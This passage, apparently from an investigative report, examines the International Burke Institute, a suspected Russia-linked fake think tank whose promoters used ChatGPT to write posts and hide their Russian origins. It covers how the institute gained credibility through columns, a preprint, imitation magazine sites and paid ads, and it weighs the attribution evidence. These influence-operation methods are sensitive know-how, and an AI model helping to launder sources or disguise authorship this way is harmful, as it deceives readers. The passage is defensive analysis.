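These definitions don't depend on how many people saw the material. A post read by half a million members of one Facebook group would stay in Category One, while a few little-read posts could reach Category Three by getting into different communities on different platforms.

IBI's promoters posted on five platforms, which easily meets the Category Three requirement for multiple platforms. It is less clear whether they met the other requirement, reaching several communities. OpenAI mentions "some indications of breakout to authentic audiences" without describing them, and its choice of the lower end of the category suggests that they were weak. The Telegram followers may have been one of these indications.

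An operation reaches Category Four only if the mainstream media carry its material. Whether IBI did depends on how one counts several articles that outside publications ran.

### One column in two publications

The index reached established publications before IBI released it. JNS, a news agency for Jewish newspapers, ran Avraham's opinion piece on its site, announcing that the full list would come out in December. Avraham called the index a mirror for governments and promised that it would confront many of them with "measurable realities". The column gives no scores and does not say how any particular country did, so readers had no results to check.

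Avraham also wrote that the institute's work went beyond research and included "institutional diagnostics", strategic risk assessments and long-term resilience programmes. Avraham claimed to work with governments but didn't name any. A reader could easily have taken the institute for an established consultancy with clients in several countries, though its website had only recently become active.

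The Jewish Exponent, a Philadelphia newspaper, ran the same text with a photograph credited to JNS. Local newspapers generally rely on news agencies to check what they send, so the reprint is weak evidence that anyone at the Exponent had looked into the institute.

Avraham clearly disclosed the connection to IBI in the column, whose second paragraph begins "As an expert of the International Burke Institute". The biographies in the two publications did not mention IBI. JNS introduced Avraham as head of the Dona Gracia Center for Diplomacy, while the Exponent described Avraham as a news editor and political analyst at JerusalemOnline.

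On 17 November 2026, almost three months after OpenAI's report, the column on JNS's site had no correction or editor's note. JNS may have seen nothing to correct, because exposing the institute behind an opinion piece about sovereignty doesn't make the piece false. A note would still help readers who find the column through a search and assume the institute is reputable.

### Three blog posts

The next three articles appeared on Foreign Policy Blogs, and the index's numbers became more prominent in each:

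| Date in 2026 | Countries | Scores from the index |
|---|---|---|
| 26 January | Albania and Montenegro | None |
| 20 March | Greece and the United Kingdom | One |
| 6 May | Portugal and Argentina | Two totals and six area scores |

In the January post, Avraham treats the index as an authority but quotes none of its results. The post compares Montenegro, which follows EU rules for its digital systems, with Albania, which is trying out AI in public administration. The facts, such as that about 95% of Albanian government services are available online, come from other sources. IBI supplies the interpretation, which Avraham introduces with phrases like "From a Burke Institute perspective". The post ends by directing readers to the institute for the full methodology and rankings.

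In March, Avraham used the name Burke thirteen times in the text of the post and gave one score, the UK's 77 out of 100 for political sovereignty. The post also contains many figures unrelated to the institute, such as the 26% fall in Greek GDP between 2008 and 2014 and the roughly €290 billion total of the three bailouts. Anyone can check these in public statistics. A reader who found them correct might then have trusted the 77 as well, although nobody outside the institute could have recalculated it.

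The May post relies on the index most heavily, building its argument on the gap between Portugal's total and Argentina's. It too cites many ordinary economic statistics, including Argentina's 23 programmes with the International Monetary Fund since 1958. The argument would be about as strong without the index, since the debt figures and repeated rescues already show which country had the more stable economy.

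Readers of the January and March posts had less information about the author than readers of the column. The biography under both posts lists Avraham's positions and a book, but neither it nor the posts mention the connection with IBI. Someone who read only these posts would have assumed that an outside journalist had looked at the available rankings and picked this one.

The omission could be an oversight, because writers reuse the same biography for years. Nothing in the column or the posts indicates that Avraham, or an editor at any of these publications, knew of a Russian link. OpenAI published its findings five months after the March post.

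### The preprint and the fabricated papers

*The Sovereignty Gap*, the preprint of 15 May, gave the index a reference that looks right in a bibliography, which a blog could not. The paper has an abstract, a version number and keywords such as "state capacity" that political scientists search for. It is on the American Political Science Association's preprint server, which uses a Cambridge web domain, so a hurried reader could mistake it for a Cambridge publication.

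The association did not endorse the index by hosting the paper, and the page carries a notice that the paper has not been peer reviewed. Citations usually omit this notice. A footnote gives the title, year and server name, so a reader has to know what a preprint is to understand that no reviewer had approved the paper.

Suppose a journalist quotes a score from the preprint, a student quotes the journalist, and a policy paper quotes both. The score now seems to have three sources, but it is no more reliable than before because they all depend on the same unpublished expert answers. This hypothetical example shows why someone might want a paper on such a server even if hardly anyone reads it there.

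Brandt reports that Meta found the operators had tried to place fabricated papers by invented authors on some academic platforms. Brandt does not name the platforms or the papers, or say whether any attempt succeeded.

*The Sovereignty Gap* was not necessarily one of those papers, as nobody has shown that its authorship is false. It describes an index that IBI had published, and its abstract openly describes the weaknesses of the scores, which would be unusual in a forgery. The association could settle the question by confirming who submitted the paper and whether that person exists.

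Whoever tried to place the fabricated papers chose a hosting site, which has few ways to catch them. It takes thousands of papers, mostly from honest users, and can't give each one the attention of a journal's reviewers, who know the field and may notice that they have never heard of the author.

### Advertisements and imitation magazines

Šlerka reports that the promoters also paid for social media advertising. Meta counted about $6,400 in ad spending across the whole network it removed, including any ads unrelated to IBI. At an assumed $10 per thousand displays, that would have bought about 640,000 displays. This is a large number compared with OpenAI's low view counts, though an ad can pass across a phone screen in less than a second.

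Šlerka adds that content appeared on websites that imitated well-known magazines, such as Forbes and Rolling Stone, and had similar names. The passage doesn't make clear whether this content was the advertising or IBI's own material. A visitor who didn't look closely at the address could have thought that a famous magazine had taken an interest in IBI.

A fake magazine could help the institute more than a fake supporter on Facebook, because readers assume that a magazine's editor chose the story. It is also easier to expose, because anyone who doubts an article on a site that looks like Forbes can search for the headline on the real Forbes site.

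These imitations make it harder to establish where the institute's work appeared. Someone compiling press coverage of IBI could credit Forbes with an article it never published. JNS and the Exponent, by contrast, are genuine publications that chose to run the columns.

### Reputable media and academic texts

The citations that Šlerka found in reputable media and academic texts are the best evidence that the institute's work had spread beyond its promoters. A citation matters more if the writer relies on the index, for example by using a score to prove that a country has lost its independence, than if the writer only lists it among a dozen attempts to measure sovereignty.

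An author who cited one of the studies on IBI's site, rather than the index, may well have been citing sound research, because so many of the papers there were copied from elsewhere. The author could then correct the reference by citing the original instead, such as the Cambridge version of Yunas Samad's article on Pakistan.

A citation of the index can't be corrected this way, because the score has no original source to cite instead. The author would have to remove the score or tell readers that nobody can reproduce it, and rewrite any argument that depended on it.

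On a literal reading of Nimmo's definition, an article in JNS or International Business Times, both genuine news outlets, might be enough to put the operation in Category Four. But a column by someone who calls herself an expert of the institute is closer to the institute promoting itself than to the media picking up its work. Nimmo does not say in his summary of the scale how to treat opinion pieces or contributed articles. The case for Category Four would be much stronger if a newsroom had quoted the index in its own reporting, as Šlerka's finding suggests may have happened.

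### Publicity after the exposure

Favourable coverage continued after OpenAI's report. The International Business Times article of 14 September has a byline, Matthew Edwards, and an AI-generated illustration. Its "Contributor Content" label suggests that it came from outside the newsroom, though readers who arrive from a search may not notice or understand the label. The publisher coded the page to keep the article out of Google News but not out of ordinary Google searches. Anyone who followed the article's link to the index after 22 October probably found the parody underwear catalogue instead.

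Most people who have heard of IBI probably learned of it from news reports about the exposure. These reports warned readers about the institute, but some described its index incorrectly. Ynetnews wrote that the index gave lower scores to Western countries "including the United States", but the index ranked the United States first. A supporter of the institute could use that mistake to cast doubt on the rest of the reporting, so journalists who write about the index need to check the table.

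### Did the institute fail, or had it only just started?

The evidence that IBI had achieved little by August 2026 is fairly strong. Its posts got few views. Of the seven outside publications described above, counting the Exponent reprint separately, four carry Avraham's text. A fifth, the preprint, introduces the index, so its author presumably had a part in it. The other two are the May blog post and the International Business Times article, which came out after the exposure. Apart from the cases Šlerka reports, there is little sign that people unconnected to the institute had started to use its work.

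All of these articles also appeared in formats where the outlet relies heavily on the writer. Columnists give their opinions, preprints are posted without peer review, and contributors supply finished texts. None of the articles is evidence that a news desk or reviewers had examined the index and found it sound. Readers still saw the outlet's name at the top of the page, which was probably the main benefit for IBI.

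The other reading is that OpenAI caught the institute early. The index was due out in December 2025, about eight months before the exposure, and academic articles often take longer than that to go from first draft to publication. Even a good index would have had few scholarly citations by August. This reading also fits OpenAI's view that what the operators built mattered more than the audience they reached.

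A low rating on the Breakout Scale is weak evidence against this reading. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that the scale works well for operations that need to go viral but has limits for those that don't need wide exposure. One of its examples is a service that used fake social media personas to promote political narratives for paying clients. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reported the service in April 2025 and called for ways to evaluate operations that build relationships rather than seek attention.

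A false institute differs from a friendly false persona, but it too can have influence without a large audience. An official who copies one score into a briefing for a minister could matter more than ten thousand people who scroll past a post. The paper's proposed framework also takes account of information inside AI models. If a model learned IBI's ranking from a blog post or a preprint, it could repeat the ranking to people who had never seen either. This possibility is a reason to look for such cases, but it isn't evidence that one has occurred.

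The first reading is better supported as an account of what had happened by August. The second is a reasonable guess about what the operators were building, but it calls for caution because anyone could describe an unsuccessful operation as a slow start. Citations from before 25 August would be evidence for the second reading if they came from authors who had no tie to IBI and relied on its scores as facts. A handful of these in respected journals would be stronger evidence than another channel with 20,000 followers.

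Finding them will take more than one search, because writers use both versions of the institute's name. The preprint also shortens the index to BSI, and International Business Times shortens it to BI.

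## Who was behind the institute?

People in Russia very likely ran the ChatGPT accounts that promoted IBI. IBI's founding documents list an Israeli national as its founder. Nobody has proved who directed the promoters and the founder, or even that the same people directed both.

Reports on the case often treat who promoted the institute and who ran its website as the same question. ChatGPT did not write the site's articles, so knowing who used it does not tell us who ran the site. In October, for example, The Insider wrote that operators in Russia had used ChatGPT to create the material the institute published, which would mean that the promoters also wrote the website.

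### Who ran the ChatGPT accounts?

OpenAI bases its answer on three clues, which are not equally useful: the operators' Russian prompts, their use of VPNs and their requests to hide any sign that they were Russian.

The prompts are weak evidence of location because many people outside Russia speak Russian. An IBI employee in Tel Aviv could have typed the same prompts.

The VPNs are stronger evidence of where the users were. ChatGPT can be reached without a VPN from Tel Aviv but not from Russia. Some people use VPNs for privacy wherever they are, but a whole cluster of accounts using them is easier to explain if the users couldn't reach ChatGPT otherwise.

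The users' requests that ChatGPT hide their Russian are the best evidence of deception. The users wanted to stop readers from guessing where they came from, which goes beyond the common request to polish English. The requests are weaker evidence of where the users were, because a Russian-speaking Israeli might have wanted the same thing.

In the part of its report on responsibility, OpenAI says the accounts "very likely originated in Russia", but elsewhere it refers to "ChatGPT users in Russia" without qualification. The cautious wording is safer to quote. OpenAI gives no percentage for "very likely". American intelligence agencies use the phrase for a probability of roughly 80 to 95%, which is a reasonable guide to what an analyst might mean, though OpenAI does not say it follows their scale.

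The company may also have evidence, such as connection records, that it has not published because doing so would help the next group avoid detection. Meta reached a similar conclusion about the accounts it removed, but as Brandt notes, it acted after reviewing information from OpenAI, so the two findings are not fully independent.

OpenAI names no company, ministry or intelligence service. Proof that the operators were in Russia would not show that the state employed them. They could have worked for a public relations firm, or for a client who never told them the purpose of the work.

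OpenAI does not name an organisation or a source of money behind the people who promoted IBI. The attribution is fuller for Rybar, a pro-Russian media operation. OpenAI blocked accounts linked to Rybar earlier in 2026, according to Ynetnews. The British government has said that Rybar coordinates with Moscow, receives money from the state-controlled defence conglomerate Rostec and has ties to Russian intelligence.

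### Who ran the website?

OpenAI could see what its users typed but had no similar view of the website. It also could not determine how the operators were connected to the few people in Israel who may have represented IBI at conferences and in article submissions. Someone who submits an article in an institute's name may be its director or a person paid for a single job.

VSquare has since investigated the founders with the news site Delfi Estonia and the Israeli outlet Shomrim. According to iPress's Ukrainian translation (2026) of that investigation, the founders had close ties to a man who had acted as a front man for the Russian presidential administration and whom the Estonian authorities suspected of spying for Russia. The translation also says that IBI's founder promoted the institute's interests among members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament.

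This is the closest reported link between the people who set up IBI and the Russian state. But the link is personal, and it involves a suspicion rather than a conviction. An Israeli could know a Russian agent for years without taking instructions from him or knowing he was an agent. A contract or a message about the institute would be much stronger evidence.

The expert who admitted taking cash to spread IBI's material later tried to withdraw the admission. VSquare's headline calls this person a journalist, and few journalists would invent a story that damaged their own reputation. The admission is therefore still some evidence that somebody was willing to pay for coverage, but it doesn't establish where the money came from.

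The bank account IBI gave for donations belonged to Dor Moriah, an organisation for Russian-speaking immigrants. Ynetnews, citing Der Spiegel, describes Dor Moriah as a charity run by Israelis with Russian and Ukrainian backgrounds and reports alleged ties to the Russian Foreign Ministry. Neither Dor Moriah nor IBI answered Der Spiegel's questions. Israelinfo reports that several people who publicly promoted IBI's material had come to Israel from Russia and had earlier taken part in Dor Moriah's events.

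The shared bank account is better evidence than attendance at the charity's events, which an immigrant may go to for company or for help with paperwork. Sharing an account normally requires some agreement about the money. IBI claimed partners without asking them, but it would have gained nothing by sending its donations to a stranger.

The alleged tie to the Foreign Ministry is much less certain. The ministry is a different part of the Russian state from the presidential administration, which oversees the Social Design Agency (SDA). Both bodies could have been involved, or neither.

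The Insider found that IBI's leadership had links to other organisations that promoted pro-Russian narratives, and to political activists, rabbis and Knesset members. It warns that politicians and public figures who took part in these organisations' events may not have known of any connection with a Kremlin campaign. The same may be true of ordinary visitors.

The operators' text appeared on accounts with IBI's own name and logo, which is hard to explain if IBI was an independent Israeli project that people in Russia merely happened to like. If strangers had opened those accounts, the institute would have had strong reason to disown them. The founding documents, however, are consistent with an independent project.

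### The plan for an institute in Israel

The case for a Kremlin connection rests largely on the SDA's leaked plan. Šlerka's newsroom has the whole document, whose title translates roughly as "Project for an NGO/institute/think tank in Israel". According to its metadata, the file was created on 28 December 2024.

The SDA's staff thought their material lacked a legitimate source, and the institute was to be that source. Its founders were to be Israeli citizens with degrees in political science. The institute could send its research to the main Western media and officially present material that publications of any standing could then cite. The document also included a marketing strategy.

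A journalist who looked up the institute's founders would have found Israelis with real degrees, including a political scientist, and would have had little reason to suspect a link to Moscow.

Blau reported for Shomrim in May 2026 that the plan was for the institute to publish dozens of papers, studies and videos every month. The budget for the first six months was 8.8 million roubles, or about $125,000, which covered offices in Haifa, legal registration, equipment and salaries for three Israeli founders. The SDA set aside roughly another 3 million roubles a month for creating and promoting content.

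The Ukrainian translation of VSquare's investigation gives about $80,000 for the same six months. The two outlets probably converted the same rouble sum at different exchange rates, since Blau's figure implies about 70 roubles to the dollar and VSquare's about 110.

Six months of running costs would have come to 18 million roubles, about twice the set-up costs for offices, equipment and founders. The total would have been 26.8 million roubles, or about $380,000 at Blau's rate. That is little for a state but a lot for a new nonprofit with no well-known backer.

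### How closely does IBI match the plan?

Le Monde drew attention to the resemblance on the day OpenAI published its report. Some parts match better than others:

| | Leaked plan | IBI |
|---|---|---|
| Country | Israel | Israel |
| Legal status | Registered institute | Nonprofit, registered in July 2025 |
| Premises | Offices in Haifa | Mailing address in Tel Aviv |
| Founders | Three Israelis with degrees in politics or related subjects | Founding documents list Igor Kaminnyk, an Israeli national |
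| Output | Dozens of papers, studies and videos a month | An index, country reports and many copied articles |
| Route to readers | Research sent to Western media for others to cite | A news agency column, blog posts and a preprint, along with social media |
| Money | 8.8 million roubles for six months, plus 3 million a month | Source of funds not established |

The matches on registration and an Israeli founder are weak evidence, because anyone who wanted a convincing institute in Israel would need both. Haifa is a minor mismatch, since plans change and a mailing address costs much less than an office.

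IBI's output differs more from the SDA's plan. The SDA budgeted generously for new content, but nearly everything published under the experts' names in OpenAI's sample was copied. If the SDA did fund IBI, much of that budget apparently wasn't spent on new content. Blau's account of the plan also includes no sovereignty index, IBI's most distinctive product.

The purposes match much better. Both the plan and IBI involved an apparently independent Israeli source that others could quote, and both would have served Russian narratives. The themes overlap too. Lyndell and Aronov found "Get America out of Europe!" among the slogans in SDA documents about Doppelgänger, its campaign of counterfeit news websites. In its report on Germany, IBI also objected to dependence on American bases. But that theme is also common among people who don't support Moscow.

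The timing is the most striking part. Someone registered ibi.institute on 22 February 2025, exactly eight weeks after the date on the SDA's file.

The founders could not have taken the idea from the press. Blau reported on the plan in May 2026, when IBI had already been publishing for months. The translation of VSquare's investigation gives May 2025 as the date a hacker released the files, but this conflicts with the other accounts and with the leak itself, which includes material from 2026. Even that date is three months after IBI's domain was registered. Either someone who had seen the plan helped to start IBI, or somebody else had the same idea at about the same time.

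The resemblance is good reason to suspect the SDA, but does not prove its involvement. A different group would have had to choose the same country and start within a few weeks of the SDA. That could still be a coincidence, since Russian operators had used false research and news organisations before, and Israel would suit anyone who wanted Russian-speaking staff and a non-Russian address.

### Did the SDA carry out its plan?

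Šlerka found no evidence that the SDA ran IBI and no overlap between their technical infrastructure. VSquare later wrote, in iPress's translation, that this work had linked the institute to the SDA. The only link Šlerka made was to compare IBI with the SDA's plan.

Investigators making this kind of comparison typically look for links such as shared servers or tracking codes. A match would have been strong evidence of a connection, but finding no match is only weak evidence against one, because under the plan Israelis would have run the institute and could have bought their own web hosting.

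The SDA was also careful about security. *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal 'Cognitive Strikes' on the West* (Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky, 2026) describes a conversation from June 2025 about physically disconnecting the webcams and microphones on office laptops. People this worried about leaks would probably avoid putting a secret institute on a server that others had already traced to them.

The plans in the leak were not necessarily carried out. One file reports on an operation in which people left severed pigs' heads outside mosques in and around Paris, and a Serbian court convicted three men over it. Another file contains a plan to deface a Paris monument to Charles de Gaulle, which was apparently never carried out. The Israeli institute may have been set up, or it may have remained a plan.

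One document in the leak, a list of eight projects for 2026, counts slightly against the SDA's involvement. Laine and colleagues describe six of the projects, and none is an institute in Israel. One is a site called the World Center for Strategic Studies, apparently meant to influence Western think tanks. It was registered on 30 March 2026, and its analyses have no named authors. If the SDA already controlled IBI, with its index and its hundreds of names, starting again with an anonymous website would be a little odd. But a list of new projects might well leave out one that was already running.

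If the SDA did run IBI, the orders probably came from Russia's presidential administration. The leaked chats show Sofia Zakharova, a senior official there, dealing with funding for the SDA's projects. In one message she writes that "we're waiting for the go-ahead from SVK", the initials of Sergei Kiriyenko, the administration's first deputy chief of staff. An FBI agent testified in a 2024 affidavit that the company was under the administration's "direction and control". But none of the reporting on the leak describes a go-ahead for the institute in Israel, and Blau saw no indication in the files that anyone had established it.

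Laine and colleagues say that many of the files have no identifiable author, so a plan could have come from the SDA, the presidential administration or somewhere else. Neither the SDA nor the administration answered their questions.

The Insider goes further than Šlerka and treats the creation of IBI as part of a Kremlin-linked operation. Lyndell and Aronov's investigation includes a section on how the Kremlin created fake "expert centers". The Insider's follow-up article supports this with SDA documents about setting up supposedly independent research centres abroad, the links of IBI's leadership, and denials from IBI's supposed partners. The documents show that the SDA wanted such centres, and the leadership's links make it plausible that IBI was one of them. The partners' denials show that IBI lied about them, but not who controlled it. The article cites no instruction or payment from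 the SDA to IBI.

The underwear parody on IBI's website mocks the SDA's head and a propaganda site associated with Doppelgänger. It is not evidence of a connection, because whoever made it had presumably just read The Insider's investigation.

The SDA is therefore the best-documented suspect, because nobody has found a similar plan by anyone else. But Israelinfo calls the SDA one of several Russian contractors for information campaigns, so a rival could have pursued the same idea. An Israeli founder could also have started IBI first and then looked for support in Moscow.

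The people who represented IBI in Israel may not have known about any of this. The plan for the de Gaulle monument required the perpetrators to "be certain that they are operating in the interests of Ukraine", so in that case they were meant to be wrong about who had sent them. Someone hired by an Israeli nonprofit to speak about sovereignty would be easier to mislead, because the job is legal and sounds respectable.

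### What does IBI deny?

In its statement of 26 August, which The Jerusalem Post quotes, IBI rejected Le Monde's article partly because the article "implicitly links it to foreign information operations".

IBI's reply that it operates in Israel is at least partly true, as the registration shows. But it doesn't answer the accusation, because an institute can be in Israel, with Israeli founders and a proper registration, and still take directions from abroad, which is what the SDA's plan called for.

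In IBI's favour, nobody has shown that it takes orders from Moscow, and OpenAI itself leaves open what the relationship is. It would also be hard for any organisation to prove that nobody secretly controls it.

Still, IBI could answer several narrower questions, such as who founded it, who pays for it, and whether it ran the social media accounts with its name and logo. If it did run them, it could explain how text from ChatGPT users in Russia came to appear there. If it hired a marketing firm that turned out to employ people in Russia, a contract or an invoice would support that explanation. Neither Brandt nor The Jerusalem Post reports that the statement addressed any of this.

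The denial was also unsigned, which makes it less persuasive than one signed by a director, because no individual risks their reputation if it proves false. An innocent institute might keep its leaders' names private for their safety, but it would then need another way to show who was in charge, such as letting a reporter meet them.

### Was IBI as unusual as OpenAI thought?

OpenAI wrote in August that it had never before disrupted a Russia-linked operation "that went to such elaborate lengths". According to Israelinfo, Ben Nimmo of OpenAI's investigations team thought the operation combined sophisticated planning with careless work.

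OpenAI's claim covers only operations it had disrupted, and the company had been releasing chatbots for less than four years. Meta had earlier removed a Russian network with a supposed think tank in Turkey, and Peace Data had posed as a news organisation in 2020. These cases don't contradict OpenAI, but they show that IBI was a new version of an old method. They also weaken the argument that only the SDA could have thought of a fake institute in Israel.

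The claim held for only about six weeks, until OpenAI reported on the Social Research Center in Latin America, which it rated two categories higher than IBI on the Breakout Scale. It is arguable which was more elaborate, since IBI had its index and a much more impressive list of names. But the Center managed local employees who didn't know whom they worked for, which is harder than copying articles onto a website.

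These organisations also leave investigators with different sources. The World Center for Strategic Studies has no named authors to contact. The professors on IBI's list could tell reporters that they had never heard of the institute, but not who was behind it. Employees may know much more, such as who interviewed them and which account paid their wages. At IBI, the founders and the few people who represented it in Israel are the most likely to have that kind of information.
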